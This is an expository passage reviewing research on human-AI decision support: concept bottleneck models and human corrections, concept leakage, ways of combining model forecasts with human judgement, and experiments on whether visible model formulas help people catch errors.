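Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) let people make the corrections in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. Twelve clinicians with expertise in dermatology each looked at ten photographs and decided whether each one showed melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model suggested a diagnosis, which was right for 70% of the photographs, and showed its values for concepts such as "plaque" and "scale". The clinicians could change each value with a slider.

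Seven of the twelve moved the sliders. They diagnosed 78.6% of the photographs correctly, against 78.0% for the five who didn't. With so few people, the study could have missed a fairly large benefit or harm.

In a second experiment, 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model that read the cards. The model's concepts included the total of the player's hand and the dealer's first card. A move counted as correct if a published strategy guide recommended it. Half the players had a model that was 99% accurate, and the other half had one that was 81% accurate. Some saw only the suggested move, some also saw the concepts, and 52 could also change the concepts, which 23 of them did.

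Seeing the model's concepts helped players choose the correct move. With the better model, they chose correctly 91% of the time when they saw its concepts and 85% when they saw only its advice. With the weaker model, the figures were 81% and 78%. Across the two models, the improvement was only just statistically significant. Players who changed concepts were not significantly more accurate than those who didn't.

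Players did agree with the model more often when they changed a concept. On those 60 moves, their choice matched the model's advice 87% of the time, compared with 77% on other moves. But Furby and colleagues counted a match with any answer the model gave, before or after the changes, so a player who moved several sliders had several chances to match. Only 77% of these choices matched the model's original advice, the same as on other moves. The players may have been adjusting the model until its advice fitted their own view.

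The clinicians, by contrast, accepted the model's original diagnosis less often when they changed a concept (66% of photographs) than when they didn't (82%). Furby and colleagues suggest that intervening helped the clinicians trust the model about as much as its 70% accuracy warranted. The clinicians may also have been more likely to change a concept when they already doubted the diagnosis.

Furby and colleagues classed 45 of the clinicians' 93 changes and 160 of the players' 243 as adjustments rather than corrections, such as moving a slider partway or moving the same one repeatedly to see what would happen. Only 14 of the clinicians' changes and 29 of the players' altered the model's answer. In most groups, the corrections improved the accuracy of the concept values but not of the model's answers, perhaps because people corrected concepts that mattered to them but carried little weight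 in the model.

### Emails and sparrows

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment with people so far. In it, 363 British adults recruited online judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and another 342 judged which of two sparrows a photograph showed. Each person judged ten items, and the model was right about eight of them.

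The researchers assigned people to four groups. The first worked unaided, the second saw the model's answer, and the third saw the answer and six concepts. The fourth saw the same information as the third, but could also switch each concept on or off and see the answer update. The email concepts included "time pressure" and "reply request", and the sparrow concepts included "striped chest" and "white throat".

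| What people saw | Emails: correct | Sparrows: correct | Sparrows, model right | Sparrows, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the model | 76% | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Answer | 81% | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% | 89% | 60% |

The approximate figures follow from the others, because the model was right on exactly eight items in ten.

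With the emails, all three kinds of help improved accuracy, and none was significantly better than another. When the model was right, people in all three groups with help were correct nearly nine times in ten. When it was wrong, people who saw only its answer were correct 55% of the time, significantly less often than those who also saw the concepts (68%). Those who could edit the concepts fell in between and did not differ significantly from either group.

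In the sparrow task, only the two groups who saw concepts were significantly more accurate than unaided people. They gained by following the model when it was right. When it was wrong, all three groups with help did worse than unaided people, though none of these differences was significant. The best groups scored only about three points higher than the 80% the model alone would have scored on either task.

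People who could edit the concepts usually left errors in place. They changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the correct ones for emails, and 33% and 5% for sparrows. Suppose 10 of the 60 concept values a person saw over the ten items were wrong. At these rates, someone judging emails would fix about two of the wrong values and wrongly change four or five of the 50 correct ones. Someone judging sparrows would fix about three and wrongly change two or three.

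When two of the researchers labelled the items separately, they agreed on 90% of the sparrow concepts but only 74% of the email concepts. Some of the "spoiled" values may therefore have been reasonable differences of opinion about whether an email conveyed time pressure.

About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did so: 31 of 87 with the emails and 30 of 86 with the sparrows. Leaving them out made no difference to the email results. For the sparrows, it raised the editing group's accuracy from 83% to 86%, significantly higher than the 79% accuracy of people who saw only the model's answer. This is the study's main evidence that editing concepts helps.

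The comparison is weaker than it looks because people chose whether to edit. Those who did may have been more careful or more interested in birds, while the group that saw only the answer still included its careless members. The averages imply that people who never edited scored about 77%, compared with 82% for the group with fixed concepts, which saw the same information. The difference could be due to rounding and chance, but it suggests that the people who never edited were less engaged from the start. If so, leaving them out would raise the average even if editing had no effect.

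Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that self-selection may have played a part. They doubt that it explains everything, because leaving out the same kind of people made no comparable difference with the emails. This only partly answers the concern, since care may matter more when people are comparing unfamiliar birds than when they are reading emails. Better evidence is that active users were more accurate on the photographs where they edited a concept than on those where they didn't, but they may have edited the concepts on photographs they had studied more closely. Comparing everyone who could edit with everyone who saw fixed concepts avoids self-selection, and the difference between those groups was one percentage point.

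Even among active users, the only significant advantage over people who saw just the model's answer was on photographs it had classified correctly (91% against 85%). On photographs it misclassified, active users scored 65% against about 55%, but each person saw only two of these, too few for a reliable comparison.

Bogani and colleagues also removed the senders' addresses from the emails, because a suspicious address is a strong sign of fraud and the model had no concept for it. This made sense for a test of the concepts, but it kept out much of the knowledge that people might have added, so the study provides little evidence about whether people can contribute facts the model lacks.

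### When a true correction makes the answer worse

Interventions assume that a concept value represents only the concept it is named after. Suppose a network should give every knee with a bone spur a value of 1, but gives about 0.6 when the arthritis is mild and 0.9 when it is severe. The second stage can learn to use this difference as a measure of severity. If a radiologist then confirms the spur in a mild case, this sets the value to 1, and the model wrongly changes its grade to severe.

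Researchers call this concept leakage. A concept's estimated value $\hat C_i$ leaks if it carries more information about the answer $Y$ than the true concept $C_i$ does:

$$I(\hat C_i;\,Y) > I(C_i;\,Y).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A value can also leak information about a different concept. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) propose a separate score for each kind of leakage.

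Leakage arises because training rewards accurate answers. If the named concepts leave out something useful, the network can store it in the exact values it gives those concepts. Koh and colleagues saw the effect in a model they had trained with much more weight on predicting the arthritis grade than on predicting the concepts. When they gave it the true concept values, its error rose slightly. The model that improved most with corrections had a second stage trained on true concept values instead of the network's estimates, though it was slightly less accurate without corrections.

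Skirzyński and colleagues found a much larger effect when they used another AI system to label the robots' concepts for training. Their standard concept bottleneck model classified 72% of robots correctly before any corrections. When a computer replaced all the model's concept values with the correct ones, its accuracy fell to about 54%, little better than a coin toss.

They then ran a test that any team could copy. They rounded the model's concept values to "present" or "absent", which left its prediction for each concept unchanged. Accuracy fell by a similar amount. The model must have been using information in the exact values, and any correction, right or wrong, would remove that information.

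A model's overall accuracy does not reveal this problem. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* that if a model has enough concepts, its second stage can predict accurately even from a randomly generated concept layer.

Most researchers therefore want to reduce leakage. During training, Galliamov and colleagues penalise information that the concepts carry about the input and reward information about the answer. On the bird photographs, this raised the accuracy of one standard model from 70.8% to 72.7%, so removing surplus information need not make predictions worse. But an ordinary network reached 91.9%, which suggests that the concepts leave out a lot of useful information.

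*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and a model that uses only the listed concepts will be inaccurate. With only 22 bird concepts, a model with very little leakage identified 48% of the birds, while one with 500 additional unnamed values identified 73%.

The proposed solution is to let extra information through but keep it separate from the values that people correct. During training, the model has to give accurate answers after a computer has set every named concept to its true value $c$:

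$$\text{minimise}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\text{loss}\big(f(g(x \mid C:=c)),\,y\big)\big].$$

As before, the network $g$ estimates the concepts and $f$ turns them into an answer. The extra values then have to supply what the concepts leave out, and the answer still responds when someone corrects a concept. In the 73% model, about 4.3 of the five most heavily weighted values for each species matched those in the model with little leakage, compared with only two without the special training.

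This is a good answer to the complaint that leakage always ruins interventions, but it is less convincing where people inspect a model because they distrust its data. The model learns the unnamed values from the same records as everything else, so in a hospital they could hold something like the asthma pattern where no doctor could see or correct it. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that concerns about such false patterns are legitimate but sets them aside because all neural networks can learn them. That is true, but the 1990s team rejected a neural network to avoid them. A model without leakage would be less accurate on average, but doctors could see everything its answer depended on.

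Passing on information beyond the named concepts doesn't reliably make up for a missing concept. Skirzyński and colleagues tested three designs that do this. When foot shapes were missing from the list, none did better than an ordinary black box, even after a computer had corrected every concept. One design had recorded the unfamiliar foot shapes, but in a form its second stage had not learned to use.

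### Choosing what to ask, and allowing for mistakes

People have limited time, so it matters which concepts they check. In the sparrow example, the score was −0.85, and switching "white throat" to absent would lower it further, so checking the throat could not change the answer. Switching either of the other two concepts would push the score above zero. A program could work this out in advance and ask the user only about the chest.

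Koh and colleagues corrected the X-ray concepts in a fixed order, which they worked out on separate data, and the bird concepts in a random order. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that the field still lacks a principled approach. Skirzyński and colleagues pick uncertain concepts that are most likely to change the answer. The table gives their robot model's accuracy when all its concepts were correct. An ordinary black box scored 88% on the same task.

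| Who makes the corrections | None | Up to 1 concept | Up to 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computer that is always right | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| A simulated expert, right 80% of the time | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| A language model, right about 80% of the time | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

One well-chosen question gave almost all of the possible benefit. When the expert sometimes erred, asking more questions made the result worse, probably because a correction helps on average only if the person reads that concept more accurately than the model does. The model detected knees no better than chance, so an expert who is right 80% of the time was a great improvement. The same expert would add more errors than they removed on a concept that the model reads correctly 95% of the time.

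The language model was about as accurate as the simulated expert overall, but its answers about knees, the concept where help was most needed, were no better than guesses. When Skirzyński and colleagues swapped only the two sets of answers about knees, the language model became more useful than the expert. An expert's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether their corrections will help.

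When a model responds strongly to corrections, a mistaken correction also does more harm. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) compares designs on the bird photographs and finds that those whose answers depend more on the concept values gain more from correct interventions and lose more from incorrect ones. Espinosa Zarlenga mentions several papers on when and where to intervene, including one by Pugnana and colleagues on experts who are sometimes inaccurate.

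Checking also takes time that the model was supposed to save. In another test by Skirzyński and colleagues, a model checked completed Sudoku grids using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and passed uncertain grids to a person. With blurry images, it could decide 59% of grids without help. If a person checked up to three concepts in each uncertain grid, it could decide 71%, which saved 67% of the work after subtracting the person's effort. If the person checked all 27, it could decide 89%, but the saving was still 67%.

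### When to offer interventions

Bogani and colleagues recommend interventions for tasks where people are unsure of the answer, can easily recognise the concepts, and are willing to use the controls. A team can check with little effort whether the concepts are easy to recognise by having two experts label the same cases separately. If the experts often disagree about a concept, as the researchers did about the emails, correcting it will mostly replace the model's output with one person's opinion.

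The same labels show which concepts the experts read better than the model, and the team could make only those editable. The team should also check whether accuracy drops when it rounds the model's concept values. If accuracy drops, even correct edits may make predictions worse, and the team should retrain the model before letting anyone edit it. It should add concepts for facts that experts often want to enter, just as it should add inputs for recurring reasons for overrides.

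If few people are likely to use the controls, showing the concepts without them may be enough. In the blackjack, email and sparrow experiments, people who could only look at the concepts did about as well as those who could also change them. The main argument for adding the controls comes from an exploratory analysis of the sparrow data, in which people who saw concepts the model had misread, but could not change them, seemed more inclined to reject the model's answer even when it was right. People who could change the concepts did not seem to have this tendency.

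## Combining the model's answer with a person's judgement

When a doctor knows something that no input or concept covers, someone has to decide how far it should shift the model's finished answer.

### How far a new fact should move the risk

Suppose a model puts a patient's risk of dying at 5%. The doctor notices that the patient cannot finish a sentence without gasping, and knows that this is ten times as common among patients who die as among those who survive. As with the seizure score, the doctor should multiply the odds. A risk of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, so the new odds are 10 to 19 and the new risk is

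$$\frac{10}{10+19}\approx 34\%.$$

But patients who gasp like this are always breathing fast, and the model has breathing rate as an input. Its plot shows that this patient's rate has already multiplied the odds by five. Only a factor of 10/5 = 2 is new, and the risk is

$$\frac{2}{2+19}\approx 9.5\%.$$

The division is exact only if gasping never occurs without fast breathing and is unrelated to the model's other inputs. Otherwise it is a reasonable first guess.

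If missing a sick patient is five times as bad as a false alarm, the doctor should act when the risk is above one in six. Reaching that threshold from 5% means multiplying the odds by 3.8, so the doctor should admit the patient if the whole factor of ten is new, but not if only a factor of two is. Reading the model helps the doctor see what it has already counted, even if the model has no mistakes. A list of inputs would reveal the overlap, but the plot also shows how large it is.

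### Five ways to join two judgements

The doctor in this example is free to adjust the answer by any amount. A hospital could also choose a stricter rule.

| Rule | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Free adjustment | A person who knows how reliable both judgements are and how much they overlap | The person trusts their own judgement too much, or counts the same evidence twice |
| Fixed weighted average | One weight, set from past cases | A decisive fact gets too little weight and a hunch too much |
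| Override only for listed reasons | A list of checkable facts with large effects | Nobody thought to list the fact that matters |
| The person's observation as a further input | Past cases in which people recorded it | Rare facts have too few past cases |
| Statistical combination of separate answers | Independent answers, confidence ratings and known outcomes | All answers given with the same confidence count alike, whatever the reason |

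A team can use odds to help decide which reasons for an override to list. If the predicted risk of death is 5% and the threshold is one in six, a single fact justifies an override only if it is at least 3.8 times as common among patients who die as among those who survive, after allowing for the model's inputs. A fixed list excludes hunches, but also most of the rare, decisive facts that the model lacks, because they are too varied to list. The team could also allow overrides based on any unlisted fact that a colleague can verify, and review those cases afterwards.

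### Giving the model the same weight every time

People who are free to adjust often drift towards a fixed average without meaning to. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, call this naive advice weighting. A person settles on

$$\text{final forecast} = w\cdot\text{algorithm's forecast} + (1-w)\cdot\text{own forecast}$$

and keeps $w$ the same whether or not they know anything the algorithm doesn't.

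For example, a shop's algorithm forecasts sales of 100 umbrellas in each of two weeks, and the manager forecasts 150 and 110. The manager always overestimates ordinary demand by 10, but also knows that a festival in the first week will add 40 sales. The best forecasts are therefore 140 and 100. Averaging the algorithm's and the manager's forecasts gives 125 and 105, which is too low in the first week and too high in the second. The manager's forecast should get 80% of the weight in the first week and none in the second, so no constant weight is right for both.

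In an online experiment, people forecast demand for 20 products after seeing an algorithm's forecasts. They did tend to average the algorithm's forecasts with their own using a constant weight, which raised their error by between 20% and 61%. In a second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues told people which inputs the algorithm used, which cut the error by 25%. In a third, the researchers cut the error by 34% by steering people away from averaging and towards adjusting the algorithm's forecast only for their private information. In the umbrella example, this would mean starting from 100 and adding either 40 or nothing.

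These results are good evidence for telling people what a model takes into account, but weaker evidence for showing them the calculation, because a list of inputs helped even when the algorithm was a black box. The list is enough when the model is missing a fact, as in the broken-leg case, but in the pneumonia project it could have done harm. A doctor who saw asthma on the list might reasonably assume that the model had handled it correctly, and so not correct the answer. Only the calculation shows that the model treated asthma as lowering a patient's risk, when it should have raised it.

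Another weakness of free adjustment is that people may give too little weight to the model's confident answers. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found this among people who checked facts with the help of AI predictions. They did so mainly because they overrated their own judgement, and less because they distrusted the AI. The best policy let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the rest, along with its prediction. Nearly all of the benefit came from dividing up the cases, rather than from showing people the prediction.

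That policy would be risky where broken legs are common. A model can be confident because the decisive fact is missing from its inputs, and under this policy nobody would look at the case.

### Asking for the adjustment instead of the forecast

A person's forecast mixes their private information with their own, often erratic, reading of facts the algorithm already has. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes instead asking the person how much the algorithm should change its forecast to account for information it doesn't use. The algorithm then uses the answer as another input, with a weight determined by past cases.

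The paper proves, for simplified models, that this question leads to more accurate predictions than asking for a forecast, because people make random errors. Suppose that private facts shift sales by an amount $z$, that the person misjudges this shift by $e_1$, and that they misjudge the ordinary facts by $e_2$. After the algorithm has subtracted everything it can predict from its own inputs, the two kinds of reply leave it with

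$$\text{forecast: } z+e_1+e_2,\qquad \text{adjustment: } z+e_1.$$

Suppose $z$, $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent and have standard deviations of 10, 5 and 10 umbrellas. The private facts then account for 100/225, or 44%, of the variation in the forecasts and 100/125, or 80%, of the variation in the adjustments, so the adjustments are a much better guide to the private facts. If someone read the ordinary facts with perfect consistency, $e_2$ would be zero and the two questions would work equally well.

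This approach partly solves the problem of rare facts. A hospital may never see enough broken legs to estimate their effect, but it can pool all the adjustments its doctors make, whatever their reasons. But a weight learned mainly from small, doubtful adjustments will also shrink a large and justified one. The approach also requires at least a list of the algorithm's inputs, because people need to know what it uses before they can say what it leaves out.

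### Combining answers that people and models give separately

A team can also have the person and the model answer separately, then combine their answers with a statistical procedure. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) tested this with 1,200 photographs, each distorted to four degrees. Five image-classification networks and 145 people sorted the photographs into 16 classes, such as "bear" and "oven". The people also rated their confidence as low, medium or high.

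The procedure assumes that each person or network has an underlying score for every class, and that the right class tends to score higher than the wrong ones. It uses pictures with known answers to estimate how large this difference is, how noisy the scores are, and how closely the person's scores follow the network's. It then works out the most probable class for each new picture.

On the most distorted pictures, combining only the people's and the networks' answers gave 64% accuracy. Adding the people's confidence ratings raised this to 69%, and adding the networks' scores instead raised it to 71%. Using both, and correcting for the mistakes each side typically made, raised it to 75%.

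Steyvers and colleagues also worked out when a person and a network do better than two people or two networks. Let $a_H$ and $a_M$ be the strengths of the person and the network, meaning the typical gap between right and wrong classes divided by the noise, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their scores. The strength $r$ of the pair is given by

$$r^2=\frac{a_H^2+a_M^2-2\rho\,a_H a_M}{1-\rho^2}.$$

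In their data, the correlation was roughly 0.33 between a person and a network, 0.62 between two people and 0.71 between two networks. At these values, the mixed pair does best only if the network is between about 0.8 and 1.4 times as strong as the person. If a person's scores were uncorrelated with a network's, the range would widen to between about 0.5 and 2.4. A hospital choosing between its model alone and its model plus a doctor faces an easier comparison, but the doctor should still not be much weaker than the model and should make different mistakes.

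The procedure is slow to run and hard to extend beyond two members. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, replace it with a logistic regression. For a choice between two options, it is essentially

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\sum_i \beta_i\,s_i\,c_i,$$

where $s_i$ is +1 or −1 depending on which option member $i$ chose, $c_i$ is that member's confidence, and $\beta_i$ is a weight learned from past cases. With one doctor and one model, a person could work this out by hand.

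In one test of this method, neuroscientists and three Llama 2 language models had to tell the real abstract of a study from a version with altered results. The language models were slightly more accurate than the experts, yet adding a person improved every team of models. The improvement was not reliable without the confidence ratings. But in the test with distorted photographs, the ratings made no difference to teams that included a person, so a team should check whether the ratings help in its own task.

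Yáñez and colleagues chose language models, including Llama 2, that were only a little better than the experts, because people may have nothing to add to a far better model. The language models of 2026 are much stronger than Llama 2, which dates from 2023, so the same experts would probably contribute less today.

These methods suit routine differences of opinion better than broken-leg cases, where the person knows a decisive fact that the model lacks, because they take in the person's answer and confidence but not the reason. Suppose that, among patients with the same predicted risk, doctors give confident warnings four times as often for those who die as for those who survive. A confident warning then raises a 5% risk to 17%, whether the doctor has a hunch or has just seen the patient collapse. Doctors must answer before they see the model's output, because the weights apply only to answers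 given without seeing it.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A procedure that estimates the correlation between two answers automatically accounts for evidence they share, but a person has to do so deliberately. Experiments have found that people often treat sources as independent when they are not, a mistake economists call correlation neglect.

In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) describe a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5%, and two independent flags raise it to 83%. But if both flags are based only on the same blood test, the second adds no information and the probability stays at 6.5%. A doctor who overlooks this may treat a patient who probably doesn't have the disease.

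Their theory shows when an AI system's advice makes a person's estimate worse because the person ignores the overlap between the system's information and their own. The person and the AI system each estimate a number by averaging many small clues, each of which equals the truth plus some random error. Let $\lambda$ be the share of the AI system's clues that the person already has. The precision of an estimate is one divided by the variance of its error. Let $\tau_H$ and $\tau_A$ be the precisions of the person's and the AI system's estimates, and $\tau_0$ the precision of what everybody knew beforehand.

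A person who ignores the overlap weights each estimate by its precision, which would be correct if the two had no clues in common. Their mean squared error is

$$\frac{\tau_0+\tau_H+(1+2\lambda)\,\tau_A}{(\tau_0+\tau_H+\tau_A)^2},$$

compared with $1/(\tau_0+\tau_H)$ for the person alone. The advice therefore makes them worse off when

$$\tau_A<(2\lambda-1)(\tau_0+\tau_H).$$

If the person already has less than half of the AI system's evidence, the right-hand side is negative and the advice always helps. If they have more than half, advice from a weak system does harm.

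For example, let $\tau_0 = \tau_H = 1$ and $\tau_A = 0.5$. The person alone has an error of 0.50, and the AI system alone has an error of 0.67.

| Share of the system's evidence that the person already has | Error if the person allows for the overlap | Error if the person ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 60% | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.54 |

A stronger system would make up for the double counting, but it may then do better without the person. In this example, if the overlap exceeds 75% and the person ignores it, the person and system together never outperform the better of the two alone, however strong the system is. Amin and colleagues conclude that as AI systems improve, relying on the system alone eventually becomes best unless people learn to use its advice better.

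That conclusion depends on the kind of world they describe. All the clues are about equally informative and the overlap is the same in every case, so there are no broken legs, the rare facts that should override the model's answer. The person also knows exactly how reliable both estimates are and errs only by ignoring the overlap, whereas the fact-checkers also overrated their own judgement. Nobody has yet measured the overlap in a real hospital or court.

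Amin and colleagues suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss, or designing displays that help people allow for the overlap between the system's information and their own. An inspectable model could serve as such a display, since a doctor can go through its inputs and mark those they had already considered.

### Showing people selected facts

Another proposal avoids the problem of combining two estimates by showing the person facts instead of an estimate. In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) consider an algorithm that reads a long record and highlights a few facts, which the person weighs with anything else they know. The person can check each fact, and there is no second estimate for them to double-count.

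The facts worth showing differ from case to case. For unrelated yes-or-no facts, the best choice is to show those with the largest surprise,

$$(x_i-p_i)^2,$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if the fact is true of this patient and 0 if it isn't, and $p_i$ is the share of patients for whom it is true. Suppose that half of all patients have high blood pressure and 10% have asthma. If the algorithm had to show the same fact every time, it should choose blood pressure, which varies more. But for a patient with asthma, the surprise is 0.25 for blood pressure and 0.81 for asthma, so it should show the asthma.

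Guo and Spiess used data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis to simulate readers who were shown facts about each home. When an algorithm chose up to ten facts separately for each home, the readers' error was less than half what it was with a fixed list. The readers also did better with the chosen facts than with all 43 available facts other than the price, because the algorithm left out facts that would have misled them.

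How well highlighting works depends on whether readers consider why the algorithm selected the facts it shows. A reader who knows the selection rule can infer that the omitted facts were probably unremarkable. An algorithm designed for such readers can convey two facts by showing one, for example by showing the first when they match and the second when they differ. But this kind of scheme can be far worse than a simple one for readers who don't know the rule, and the best version can be impractical to compute. Guo and Spiess therefore recommend designing for people who take the facts at face value.

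The simulated readers knew exactly how the characteristics of homes relate to one another and had the same objective as the algorithm. Real doctors may not know exactly how patients' characteristics relate, and they may have a different objective. In the pneumonia project, the problem was what the algorithm had learned. An algorithm that highlighted unusual facts would have shown doctors that a patient had asthma, and they would have applied their own knowledge of asthma. But an algorithm that picked facts to bring the doctors' estimates closer to its own would have left asthma out, since any doctor who saw it would have raised their estimate of the risk.

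### Why visible reasons can make advice less persuasive

People are sometimes less willing to follow a model when they can see its reasons. *Attribution and Persuasion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) offers a theory of why. Suppose a doctor finds no sign of cancer in a scan, but the model's answer is "cancer". The model may have detected a spot that the doctor overlooked, which they call an attention difference. Or it may have given more weight to a spot that the doctor saw and dismissed, which they call a comprehension difference. In their theory, doctors always change their minds about a spot they overlooked, but they change their minds about a spot they dismissed only if they are unsure enough of their own interpretation.

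Suppose the doctor would put the chance of cancer at 80% after learning that the model had found a spot the doctor overlooked, and at 35% after learning that it had only interpreted the same spots differently. If both reasons are equally likely and the model doesn't give its reason, the doctor averages the two estimates, gets 57.5%, and follows the model every time. If the model gives its reason, the doctor follows it only half the time but is right in 72.5% of cases overall instead of 57.5%.

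How often people follow a model is a poor measure of how useful its reasons are. A doctor who sees that the model treats asthma as protective, and rejects its answer for that reason, is right to disagree with it.

The theory assumes that doctors and models sometimes miss a sign but rarely detect one that isn't there. If they often detected false signs but never missed real ones, hiding the reasons would make the model less persuasive. The theory also assumes that doctors know how good their own judgement is and update their beliefs perfectly. Overconfident doctors would reject more of the model's interpretations once they could see them, including some that were correct.

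Li and colleagues find that hiding the reasons can improve decisions. Doctors who want to look competent may refuse to defer to a model on a question of interpretation, because anyone reviewing the case would take it as a sign of weak judgement. If nobody can see the reasons, even the best doctors would follow the model, so deferring to it doesn't suggest weak judgement. Overall accuracy then improves if enough of the doctors interpret scans less well than the model.

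Letting doctors consult the model in private can also remove the stigma while still showing them its reasons. But if the hospital records only their final decisions, it cannot find out how often they overrode the model or whether they were right to do so.

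## Whether seeing the computation helps people catch mistakes

In a series of experiments on apartment prices, people who could see a model's simple formula, and understood it well, usually corrected its worst error less than people who could not see the formula. Advocates of inspectable models expect the opposite. They think people will more easily notice that an answer is wrong, and so be able to correct it, when they can see the calculation.

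### The apartment experiments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) reports four online experiments with 3,800 Americans. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including its number of bedrooms and bathrooms, floor area and distance from the subway. Most also saw a linear model's prediction of the price. Depending on the participant, the model used either two of those facts or all eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden.

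The researchers matched the two models so closely that their predictions, rounded to the nearest $100,000, agreed on every apartment but one. Differences in people's estimates therefore came from how the model looked, because what it predicted was almost always the same. The two-input model was

$$\text{price} = 350{,}000\cdot\text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000\cdot\text{square feet} - 260{,}000.$$

The weak point is the bathrooms. The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, which the formula prices at

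$$1{,}050{,}000 + 726{,}000 - 260{,}000 = \$1{,}516{,}000.$$

The formula would price the same apartment at $816,000 with one bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms, which hardly anyone would want, add $700,000. The researchers also used a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It sold for $649,000, but the formula prices it at $1,190,000.

In the first experiment, people practised on ten apartments and learned the true price of each. They then judged twelve more without learning the true prices, and the two odd apartments always came last. For each of the twelve, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate.

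People who saw the two-input formula were much better than the others at guessing the model's predictions, so they had evidently understood it. Yet on ordinary apartments, their own estimates were no closer to the model's than those of people who had the eight-input model with hidden weights. People with a model were more accurate than people without one, but they would have been more accurate still if they had copied its predictions.

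For the odd apartments, people without a model gave lower and more sensible prices than people with one, which suggests that participants knew extra bathrooms add little to the value of a one-bedroom apartment. People with a model raised their prices towards its high prediction, and for the three-bathroom apartment they did so more when they could see the weights.

The later experiments varied the procedure to find out why.

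| Experiment | People | Procedure | Did people who saw the weights correct the three-bathroom price less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Guess the model's prediction, see it, then estimate | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | The same, with all prices divided by ten | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | Estimate every price before hearing of the model, then revise | No significant difference |
| 4, no warning | 397 | See the prediction, then estimate | Yes |
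| 4, with warning | 403 | The same, with a message about the unusual layout | No significant difference |

The effect is reliable but not large. The published test statistics imply that, in the first experiment, people who saw the weights stayed about $37,000 closer to the model's prediction of roughly $1.5 million, a difference of about a fifth of the typical spread between people's answers. In the second and fourth experiments, the effect was about a third of the spread. Seeing the formula made people somewhat worse at correcting the error, though it didn't stop them from noticing it. Supporters of visible formulas would have predicted an improvement.

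The third experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model. If $u_1$ is a person's first estimate, $m$ the model's prediction and $u_2$ the revised estimate, the weight of advice is

$$\frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}.$$

Someone who starts at $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and revises to $1.2 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. The weight did not differ significantly between the visible two-input model and the hidden eight-input one. Telling people that the predictions came from a human expert rather than a model also made no significant difference to the weight.

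### Why a visible formula might get in the way

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that visible weights overload people with information, so they may not notice that an apartment has three bathrooms and one bedroom. The fourth experiment supports this, because the harm from visible weights disappeared when a red message pointed out the odd combination. An analysis they had not planned in advance also supports it. People made the worst estimates on ordinary apartments when they saw the visible eight-input model, which was the most crowded display.

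But the two-input formula contains only three numbers, which is not much information. The number of inputs also had no strong effect on whether people corrected the three-bathroom price, even though eight visible weights should overload people more than two.

Another possible cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number you have just seen. In the first two experiments, people gave their final estimate with their guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. Those who knew the formula had correctly guessed a very high number, while the others had guessed lower, apparently because they assumed that any sensible model would allow for the strange layout. The effect remained in the fourth experiment, which left out the guessing, so anchoring on the guess cannot be the whole explanation.

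A third possibility is that the formula makes the high price seem justified. A person who can see that bathrooms contribute $1,050,000 knows how the model reached $1.5 million, and may mistake that explanation for a reason to believe the price. The experiments do not rule this out. The warning would have countered this mistake as well as overload, because it also included a request to take the unusual layout into account.

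Whichever explanation is right, two changes to the procedure look promising. One is to have people make their own estimate first. In the third experiment, this removed the harm from visible weights but did not make them helpful. But in a trial version of that experiment, where people estimated each price, saw the model's prediction, and moved on to the next apartment, those with the visible two-input formula soon began to give first estimates close to predictions they had not yet seen. They had probably learned the weights and applied them. This is a benefit if the formula is good, but a hospital that wants an independent opinion from its doctors would have to collect it before they have learned the formula.

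The other change is to have software flag unusual cases. A program could easily flag every apartment with more bathrooms than bedrooms, or learn to recognise rare combinations of inputs. This would not help with a broken leg, because the inputs don't include it. It also would not have exposed the asthma pattern, because asthma is common among pneumonia patients and the program would not flag a patient for having it.

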